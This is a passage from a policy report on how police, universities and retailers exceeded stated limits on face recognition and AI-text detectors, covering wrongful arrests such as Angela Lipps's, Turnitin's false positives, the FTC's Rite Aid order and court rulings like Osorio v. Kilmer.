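The investigator may not have thought he was breaking the rule. The order required the department to make its own identification but didn't explain how, and an officer could easily believe that a photo lineup qualified. The ACLU itself makes this argument, in order to blame the department as well as the officer. Although "only a lead" clearly limits what an officer can do, it doesn't specify what he has to do next. Detroit, which settled a similar lawsuit in 2024, and Indiana have a more precise rule that bars police from arresting someone based only on a match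 followed by a lineup.

### The Fargo case

In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake military ID withdrew thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo were investigating a similar case. They ran the photo from a fake ID through their face recognition software, which pointed to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. West Fargo's police use Clearview AI, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026).

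West Fargo police gave Lipps's name to Fargo's detectives at their request. In MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo's chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, said his detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance photos of the woman in the banks. Criminals can put anyone's face on a fake ID, so even if the ID photo did look like Lipps, that was no evidence that she was the woman at the counter.

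A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps' social media and driving licence photos, and thought she was the woman in it. Her lawyers dispute the resemblance, and their complaint describes differences in build, facial features and tattoos, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). The lawyers have seen no sign that officers checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota, where she says she had never been.

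Prosecutors charged her on 1 July, and officers arrested her in Tennessee on 14 July while she was babysitting. She reached the jail in Fargo's county on 30 October and couldn't pay a $100,000 bond. According to a police timeline in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026), the detective learned on 5 December that she was there. A week later, her lawyer told prosecutors about evidence that could clear her, and the detective interviewed her on 19 December. Bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. The authorities dropped the charges on 23 December, and she left jail the next day, after 163 days in custody.

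For some of that time, Tennessee was also holding her over alleged probation violations in an unrelated case. But North Dakota held her for the last 55 days over the bank thefts alone. Lipps has said she lost her home and her car.

Zibolski at first defended the investigation, pointing out that a prosecutor and a judge had reviewed it. In March 2026 he admitted to "steps that we overlooked" and suggested that a lack of knowledge was the cause, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026). He apologised to the public but not to Lipps. A&E Crime + Investigation reports that his successor conceded the investigation "could have been more complete" but added that prosecutors might still refile the charges. Lipps is suing Fargo and the detective for $10 million. The city denies her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case,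 according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

### Other wrongful arrests

In July 2026 the ACLU counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false match, including those of Dillon and Lipps. In more than half, a witness picked the wrongly matched person from a set of photos. One man spent ten days in jail although he had been miles from the crime. Another spent almost three months in custody over a car theft after the same Jacksonville Sheriff's Office relied on a false match.

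The count has probably risen since. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reported that Jacksonville officers had arrested another innocent man. Cases can also take years to become public. Police in St. Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, and the public learned of it in January 2025. Oklahoma officers arrested Kimberlee Williams at the request of Maryland police, and her case took almost five years to become public. Some people whom police wrongly arrested in 2024 or 2025 have presumably not told their stories yet, and others may never have learned that software picked them out.

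Police leaders tend to blame the officers. After one of these arrests, Detroit's chief blamed investigative lapses, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit Police Chief says faulty police work, not facial recognition, to blame* (2023). This explanation is largely correct, though it also suits a department that wants to keep its software. A false match does little damage if an officer checks it and rules the person out. But the officers' failure to do so is also a reason to doubt that the written rule is enough, since they worked in departments that mostly knew a match was only a lead.

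Wrongful arrests are a poor measure of how often officers break the rule, because an officer who arrests the top candidate without checking will often get the right person. The Washington Post looked for violations directly, in records from 23 police departments that had kept enough detail about their use of face recognition. It reported in January 2025 that officers in 15 of them had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own policy.

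The 15 departments are about two thirds of those the Post examined, so it is hard to put the problem down to a few bad officers in Florida and North Dakota. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, goes further, concluding from the Post's work that officers "routinely ignore protocol". The figure doesn't establish this, because a department counts among the 15 whether it made one such arrest or 100. The Post could also examine only departments with usable records, and departments that keep no records may well be worse.

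### AI-text detectors in universities

Turnitin sells software that many universities use to check essays for plagiarism. In April 2023 it added a detector that estimates what percentage of each essay was written by AI. Turnitin warns universities that the detector may be wrong and advises them not to use it as the sole basis for action against a student.

The company chose to miss about 15% of AI-written text to make fewer false accusations. It puts the false positive rate below 1% for whole documents, where a false positive is a human-written document that the detector judges to be at least 20% AI-written. That seems a sensible balance, since a wrongly accused student can lose a degree, while one undetected essay does limited harm.

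A false positive rate of 1% can still affect many students. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023, after calculating that the tool could have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers that students submitted in 2022. Turnitin hadn't explained in detail how the detector worked, so a lecturer had little to examine apart from the percentage it reported.

Turnitin's own figures give a rough idea of how often a flag is wrong. In its first year, the detector checked over 200 million papers and judged about 11% of them to be at least 20% AI-written. If it wrongly flags no more than 1% of human-written papers, then about 11 of every 100 papers are flagged and at most one of those flags is wrong. A lecturer who treated every flag as proof would therefore accuse an innocent student at most about once in 11 times. That is accurate enough for deciding which students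 to talk to, but it is wrong far too often for a disciplinary hearing. In a class where hardly anyone used AI, a larger share of the flags would be wrong.

The 1% is also Turnitin's own figure, and it may not hold for every group. In 2023, Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven other detectors on 91 English test essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors classified 61% of the essays as AI-written. The study didn't include Turnitin's detector, and detectors have changed since, but a university with many foreign students has good reason to run its own test.

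A detector brought many students at Australian Catholic University under suspicion. In October 2025 the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called the figures substantially overstated but acknowledged dismissing about a quarter of the referrals. If that share also held for the AI cases, the university accused more than 1,300 students and then dropped the cases. Some had to hand over notes and search histories to defend themselves. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, with her results withheld while she was applying for jobs.

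The university stopped using the detector in March 2025. Its figures don't show how often staff broke Turnitin's rule, because the figures don't separate cases that relied only on a score from cases with other evidence, such as invented references. A dismissal also doesn't prove that a student was innocent. But the figures do reveal a gap in the rule, since a university can refuse to punish students on the basis of a score and still investigate them because of one. For the nursing student, the investigation was itself a punishment.

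Australia's university regulator advised in 2025 that AI cheating is almost impossible to detect reliably, and urged universities to redesign their assessments. Curtin University decided to turn off Turnitin's detector at all its campuses from 1 January 2026. Other universities still use detectors in 2026, typically with a policy that repeats Turnitin's advice. A university that turns the detector off no longer relies on hundreds of lecturers to follow that advice, but it gives up a tool that, by Turnitin's figures, is right about 10 times out of 11.

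### Why people go beyond the limits

The person who acts on a classifier's output is often not the person who was warned about its limits. West Fargo's police bought the face recognition software, ran the search, and decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone over the fraud in their own city. Fargo's detectives, who got the result second-hand, sent the case to prosecutors. Fargo's police chief, Zibolski, said that neither he nor his senior staff knew West Fargo had such a system, according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*. Without knowing about it, they could hardly have trained anyone in its limits.

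Even the people who run face recognition searches may not have had any training. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office found that only ten of the 196 FBI staff who had used one face recognition service had completed training in the technology. Universities have a similar problem, because an administrator signs the contract with Turnitin, but a lecturer with dozens of essays to mark reads the percentage score.

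That percentage is also easy to mistake for the probability of guilt. An 80% score from Turnitin's detector means that the software classified four fifths of the text as AI-written, but a busy lecturer may read it as an 80% chance that the student cheated. The "93% match" could be misread in the same way, and the investigator copied it into his warrant request. He would probably have been more careful with a list of ten similar faces, because at least nine of them had to be innocent.

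Developers can design systems so that users are less likely to ignore the stated limits. Turnitin, for example, stopped showing exact scores between 1% and 19% because they were less reliable. A police system could prevent officers from exporting one name without the rest of the candidate list. This would annoy officers who only want the best candidate, but any department that received the result would also get the full list, whether or not its officers had been trained.

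Checking also takes time. If each of Australian Catholic University's roughly 5,400 AI cases took three hours, the total would be 16,200 hours, or about ten people working full-time for a year. Lecturers can't save that time by judging the writing themselves. In a study published in 2024, University of Reading researchers secretly submitted AI-written exam answers, and markers failed to flag 94% of them. A lecturer who wants real evidence has to look at drafts or question the student about the essay.

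Lack of time is a poor explanation for what happened to Dillon, though. The investigator had already phoned him and searched for his vehicles, and then had more than six months to call McDonald's. According to Dillon, the investigator said on the phone that he was "convinced" it was Dillon. It seems more likely that the match had convinced him, so he discounted anything that didn't fit. More time wouldn't have fixed that, but a supervisor might have by asking what evidence there was besides the match and the lineup.

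Several people in each case could also assume that someone else had checked. Zibolski pointed to the prosecutor and the judge, and the Jacksonville Beach police pointed to the prosecutors. But a judge who reads a warrant request knows only what the police put in it. The ACLU says the request in Dillon's case included the 93% and the manager's choice of photo but left out the number plates, the scar and the 300 miles.

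### How common the failures are

Nobody publishes how many arrests follow a match, so the share that are wrongful is unknown. The 15 known wrongful arrests in the whole country over about seven years would be about one in 6,700 if police had arrested 100,000 people after a match in that time, or one in 200 if they had arrested 3,000. Either share would be higher if other cases never became public. The ACLU's original complaint puts FACES alone at more than 8,000 searches a month, or about 96,000 a year. Comparing the 15 cases with that number makes wrongful arrests look very rare, but most searches don't lead to an arrest.

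News reports also rarely mention people who keep to the limits. If Fargo's detective had looked at Lipps' bank records in May 2025, he would have dropped her as a suspect and no reporter would have written about it. The public knows about West Fargo's restraint only because Fargo's investigation went wrong. Similarly, a lecturer who sees a high score, talks to the student and decides there was no misconduct leaves no record, so universities' misconduct figures include only the cases that went further.

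The published figures for universities are also incomplete. In 2025 the Guardian surveyed British universities and found almost 7,000 proven cases of cheating with AI in the academic year 2023–24, or about five for every 1,000 students. More than a quarter of the universities that replied didn't yet record AI misuse as a separate category. "Proven" means that the university decided against the student, and the total doesn't show how many of those decisions relied on a detector alone.

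Officers in most of the departments the Post examined went beyond the published limit, so publishing a limit isn't enough to make users keep to it. The existing evidence is too weak to estimate how often an individual officer or lecturer exceeds one. British inspectors found that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, but "some" could mean 2% or 40%.

A police department could settle this with a small audit. It would take a random sample of 200 arrests that followed a match, read the files and count how many contained evidence that didn't come from the face, such as a phone record or a fingerprint. A photo lineup wouldn't count. If 30 of the 200 had no such evidence, the true share of arrests without it would probably be between about 10% and 21%. A university could do the same with its misconduct cases.

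Most police departments can't run this audit today because they don't record which arrests began with a match. Fargo has started to collect some of the data the audit needs. Under the temporary order Zibolski issued in March 2026, a unit commander must approve each case before a search and track every submission, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). The department would only have to add a record of what happened to each person whose name a search returned.

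## Who has enforced the limits

A police department that tells its officers a match is only a lead has little reason to publicly punish an officer who ignores this, because doing so would help anyone suing the department. Most enforcement has therefore come from outside the organizations that use the classifiers, through regulators, courts and developers that control a service.

### Developers that run the service

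A developer that runs a classifier on its own servers can refuse a customer, close an account or remove a feature for everyone. Microsoft announced in June 2022, in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, that its face service would stop inferring emotions, gender, age and smiles. It immediately stopped offering these features to new customers and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

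*Microsoft restricts facial recognition services, sunsets facial analysis*, from Biometric Update, quotes Natasha Crampton, then Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, on the "lack of scientific consensus on the definition of 'emotions'". She also doubted that inferences about emotion held across regions and groups of people, and was concerned about privacy. Her first two points are close to the objections Barrett and colleagues had published three years earlier.

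Removing a feature is more effective than warning about it, because nobody has to check what customers do. A restaurant chain that wanted to grade its waiters' moods with Microsoft's software could no longer buy the feature. But an app that used the smile feature to find cheerful photos, as the smile detector's card recommends, lost it too.

Microsoft kept emotion recognition in Seeing AI, its app for blind people. The scientific objection applies there too, but Microsoft designs the app and knows what it is for, and a user who hears a wrong guess about a friend's mood can ask the friend. Microsoft had no such control over what an unknown business did with an emotion score.

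The year's notice Microsoft gave is harder to defend. Companies need time to change products they have built on a service, but for that year they could keep judging people with a feature whose scientific basis Microsoft had just questioned. They could also switch to Amazon, which still offers emotion labels.

Microsoft required customers to get approval for two features of its face service that recognise who someone is. "Identify" looks for a person among many, and "Verify" checks whether two photos show the same person. Existing customers would lose access in June 2023 unless Microsoft had approved their application. Anyone could still use the service to locate a face in a photo or check whether it was blurred. According to Fortune (2022), Crampton wrote that AI systems need to be "appropriate solutions to the problems they are designed to solve", and Microsoft published examples of suitable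 uses and uses to avoid.

Screening makes customers describe their plans before they get the software, which a model card can't do. But it relies on the customer's own description. A shop could get approval to let staff unlock a storeroom with their faces, then use the software to compare its customers with photos of suspected thieves. If Microsoft looked at the shop's usage, it might notice that a business with 20 employees was submitting 3,000 different faces a week. It still couldn't tell whether a guard checked a match before throwing somebody out.

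In 2020, Microsoft also said it wouldn't sell face recognition to US police departments until a national law governed the technology. In 2024, it barred them from using its hosted version of OpenAI's models for face recognition. A ban on police use is easier to enforce than a rule about how officers treat a match, since a supplier usually knows when its customer is a police department. But police can still buy elsewhere, as the West Fargo police did from Clearview AI.

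A powerful customer can also refuse a developer's limits. The US government did so in 2026, when Anthropic sought assurances that nobody would use its general model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, although a court in California had found a parallel decision to be unconstitutional retaliation.

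Developers can't use any of these powers on a model that the deployer has already downloaded, because the copy runs without the developer's servers. The smile detector's developers could release a safer version, but a company could keep using the old one. The Norwegian students who released the academic text detector had no such control over Workado either, and the FTC had to step in to stop the company's accuracy claims.

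### Rite Aid's false matches

The FTC had brought a more serious case in December 2023 against a deployer, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid had used face recognition on customers in hundreds of its shops to spot people it suspected of earlier theft or other trouble. Staff uploaded pictures of suspects, often CCTV stills or photos from their own phones, to a watchlist of tens of thousands of people.

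When the software matched a customer to the list, it sent an alert to employees' phones. For most people on the list, the alert came with the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant staff should approach the customer, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

The FTC alleged that many of the alerts were wrong, and some of the matches it cited are highly implausible. In five days, the software sent more than 900 alerts for a single photo, from over 130 shops between New York and Seattle. In May 2020, staff in the Bronx added another photo to the list. Over the next several months, that photo produced more than 1,000 alerts, 99% of them around Los Angeles. Four of the alerts put the same person in New York and California within 24 hours.

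The Bronx photo accounted for nearly 5% of all of Rite Aid's alerts in that period, so the system must have sent more than 20,000. An employee could have found the problem in minutes by sorting the alerts by photo, without knowing how face recognition works. According to the FTC, Rite Aid didn't track false matches or keep accurate records of what happened after an alert.

Rite Aid told its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", even though more photos meant more lookalikes, as with Florida's FACES database. If the software wrongly matched a face with a given photo once in ten million comparisons, a list of 20,000 photos would produce an alert for about one innocent customer in 500.

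Staff who believed the alerts followed customers around the shop, searched them, accused them of theft in front of their families, or made them leave without their prescriptions. The news report *FTC slams Rite Aid for misuse of facial recognition technology in stores* describes an employee who searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. She was so upset that her mother missed work. The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in shops in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly White ones. (More precisely, it compared areas where each group was the largest.)

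### What the vendors had told Rite Aid

Rite Aid's first vendor said it made "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability" of its face recognition, and disclaimed responsibility for any false identification. Sceptics of model cards have this kind of statement in mind. It protects the vendor, but a shop manager can't learn from it which photos are too blurred or how many false alerts to expect.

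Although the vendor's disclaimer was nearly useless as guidance, the FTC used it as evidence that Rite Aid had been careless. The agency cited it as a reason why Rite Aid should have asked whether anyone had tested the software, which the company allegedly never did. The disclaimer probably didn't hurt the vendor, since the FTC brought the case against Rite Aid and a subsidiary.

One vendor had also advised Rite Aid that without good-quality photos "an enrollment is not useful", which is close to an input limit on a model card. Rite Aid responded by setting standards for image quality, but according to the FTC it regularly broke them by using dark and blurry pictures. After Rite Aid changed vendors, its new software let employees report bad matches. The company required them to do so but did nothing to ensure that they did.

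Ignoring a vendor's advice isn't illegal in itself. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* gives the legal basis for the allegations as Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC accused Workado of deception and Rite Aid of unfairness. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Rite Aid's customers could hardly avoid the harm, because the company didn't tell them about the cameras and told its staff not to mention them.

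The unfairness charge depended on what a reasonable company would have done: test the software, train its staff to expect false matches, use decent photos and track the results. The blurry photos counted against Rite Aid because they made harm to customers more likely, and the vendor's advice helped show that Rite Aid knew this.

### The order against Rite Aid

Rite Aid agreed to settle, so no court decided whether the FTC's allegations were true. The proposed order required the company to:

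- stop using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years;
- delete the photos it had collected, along with any models or algorithms it had built from them;
- prove that any later automated biometric security system was accurate before using it, and shut it down if its errors put customers at risk;
- notify people when it added them to such a system or acted against them because of it, and answer their complaints in writing.

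The third and fourth requirements are more useful than the ban. Written notice would let an innocent customer challenge a match, which was nearly impossible when the system was secret. The requirement to delete models prevents a company from keeping software it made from photos it collected in violation of the rules.

But the order came late. Axios' *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban* (2023) reports the company's statement that it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, before the FTC's investigation began. The FTC's announced terms included no compensation for the customers whom staff had searched or thrown out. Rite Aid was also in bankruptcy, so the settlement needed a bankruptcy court's approval. The company closed its last shops in October 2025.

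The case probably mattered more to other retailers. The FTC told companies considering similar systems to "take note", and its list of Rite Aid's failures is a fairly good guide to what they should do, such as testing the software before using it and counting the false matches afterwards. It is hard to know how many retailers took note, since a shop that drops a plan for face recognition has no reason to announce it.

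### The EU's ban and its fines

The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education is a more direct rule. It took effect in February 2025, and authorities have been able to fine companies for breaking it since 2 August 2025. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

No fine under the AI Act's banned-practice rules appears to have become public by early December 2026. The ban may have persuaded employers to drop emotion-recognition systems. But some national authorities were slow to start work, and staff may not know that a camera is scoring their mood. Without complaints or inspections, regulators can't tell from the lack of fines how many employers are complying.

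European regulators could act against emotion inference before the AI Act's ban existed. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints for using software to judge callers' emotions from recordings of their calls. The authority relied on data protection law, which, like the AI Act's ban, applies whatever the software's developer has written about its intended use.

### Osorio v. Kilmer

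People wrongly arrested after a face recognition match can sue the officer, and in November 2026 one of them won an important early ruling. Police in Kentucky had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud after software matched his face to the suspect's. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, when he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. He then sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the city of Florence, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

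Judge S. Chad Meredith denied Kilmer's request to dismiss the case, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He ruled that the Constitution forbids arresting someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that the person committed a crime.

The judge also refused Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage. This doctrine protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established, and Kilmer had argued that Osorio hadn't shown such a violation. But the requirement that police have probable cause for an arrest is much older than face recognition, and it applies even when officers use new technology that few courts have ruled on.

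Probable cause is a reasonable basis for believing that someone committed a crime. It has no fixed percentage and doesn't require guilt to be more likely than not, so a detective could argue that a good match is enough. Suppose the culprit is in the database in half of all searches, and the software ranks the culprit first in 90% of those. The top match would then be right 45% of the time, which some judges might accept. With a blurred photo or a culprit from another state, the top match might be right only 5% of the time.

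The detective usually can't tell which kind of search he has run, but he doesn't need to know if he checks the suspect's phone location or bank records. Such independent evidence is useful whether the match started with a 45% or a 5% chance of being right.

Meredith saw "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A judge's approval, which police often cite to defend a wrongful arrest, gives an officer little protection if the officer left out the fact that would have led the judge to refuse the warrant. The ACLU makes a similar complaint about the warrant request in Dillon's case.

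Osorio alleges in the complaint that Florence Police Department policy already treated a match as a lead that couldn't establish identity by itself. The policy helps Osorio argue that Kilmer should have known better. But breaking department policy doesn't by itself violate the Constitution, and US courts don't remove an officer's immunity merely because he broke it. Osorio's claims would have the same legal basis if Florence had no policy.

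At this point in a lawsuit, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and may still show that he had other evidence. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, because it comes from a single trial judge.

### Other courts and the question of corroboration

An Ohio appeals court was more lenient. Cleveland police used a facial recognition match to identify Qeyeon Tolbert as a suspect in a killing, and a detective then got a warrant to search an apartment linked to him, according to *Why Facial Recognition Technology Demands A Warrant*, a student law review article. In 2025 the court found that this use of the match hadn't violated Tolbert's right to a truthful warrant request.

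In an April 2026 brief supporting Tolbert, NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, argued that the request was misleading because the detective had left out important facts and presented his own inference as fact. It wants the courts to exclude the evidence found in the search. Unlike the damages Osorio is seeking, this would weaken the prosecution's case without costing the detective any money.

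People can't challenge a face recognition match they don't know about. *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026) describes the New Jersey Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in State v. Miles, which requires the state to disclose any use of face recognition in its investigation of a defendant and explain how the technology contributed to the case. The ruling should bring more bad matches to light, though mostly after an arrest. A New Jersey legislative committee has since advanced a bill that would limit the use of matches in arrest warrants.

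Even if every court adopted Meredith's rule, the police would still have to decide what counts as corroboration. Kilmer allegedly had only the match. The Jacksonville Beach police also had a witness who picked Dillon from a set of photos, and the investigator's lawyer could argue that this corroborated the match.

In a brief for a Detroit wrongful-arrest case, the ACLU (2024) argued that a lineup based only on a match is "inherently suggestive". The manager's choice of Dillon had this problem. Under the brief's reading of the law, a witness's identification can justify an arrest only if it is reliable. A court that agreed would want evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face, which would rule out many more arrests than Osorio's case does.

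### The Detroit settlement

Detroit already has such a rule because Robert Williams sued the city. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 over watches stolen from a shop. Face recognition software had matched his old driving licence photo to a CCTV still, and a security consultant who had seen only the video then picked him from a lineup. The city settled in June 2024, paying him $300,000 and agreeing to change how its police use face recognition.

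The settlement bars Detroit police from arresting someone on a face recognition match alone, or on a match followed by a lineup. Officers can't hold the lineup unless they have independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime. They must also be trained in the technology's risks, and the department had to review cases since 2017 in which it had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

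Unlike the Jacksonville Beach order, this rule makes clear that a lineup isn't enough. It is also harder to drop, because a federal court can enforce Detroit's settlement for four years. If the department drops the rule during that time, Williams's lawyers can go back to the judge, whereas a police chief can usually rewrite or ignore an internal order without asking anyone.

The review of old cases is also valuable because it can find wrongful arrests that never became public, and arrests based on a match alone that happened to catch the right person.

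The settlement covers only one city, and the court's power to enforce it ends in 2028. Getting it took a wrongful arrest and more than four years. A state law could impose the same rule on every department without a wrongful arrest by each one first.

### Whose rule was it?

No enforcer in these cases held a deployer to the developer's statement itself. If the developers had written nothing, the FTC could still have accused Rite Aid of using untested software to throw people out of shops, Osorio could still have sued over an arrest without probable cause, and Williams's settlement would still bind Detroit. Workado had to answer for its own advertising, which would have been just as false if the students had never described their training data.

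Microsoft comes closest to enforcing a developer's limits, since it can withdraw access from customers it hasn't approved. But for emotion inference, it removed the feature instead of enforcing limits on its use. Licence clauses could in theory bind deployers to the developer's stated limits, but no developer is known to have won a court case over a harmful use by relying on one.

Others can therefore enforce a developer's limit mainly where it overlaps with a duty that somebody else created. "Not suitable for emotion detection" overlaps with the EU's ban if the deployer is an employer, and "only a lead" overlaps with the constitutional rule on arrests. The smile detector's line about "younger audiences" overlaps with very little. This matters little when the detector is used on pensioners' holiday photos, but a clinic that used it to track whether elderly patients were becoming depressed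 could harm them. A patient who wanted to sue would have to rely on a duty in medical or consumer law, with the card as supporting evidence.
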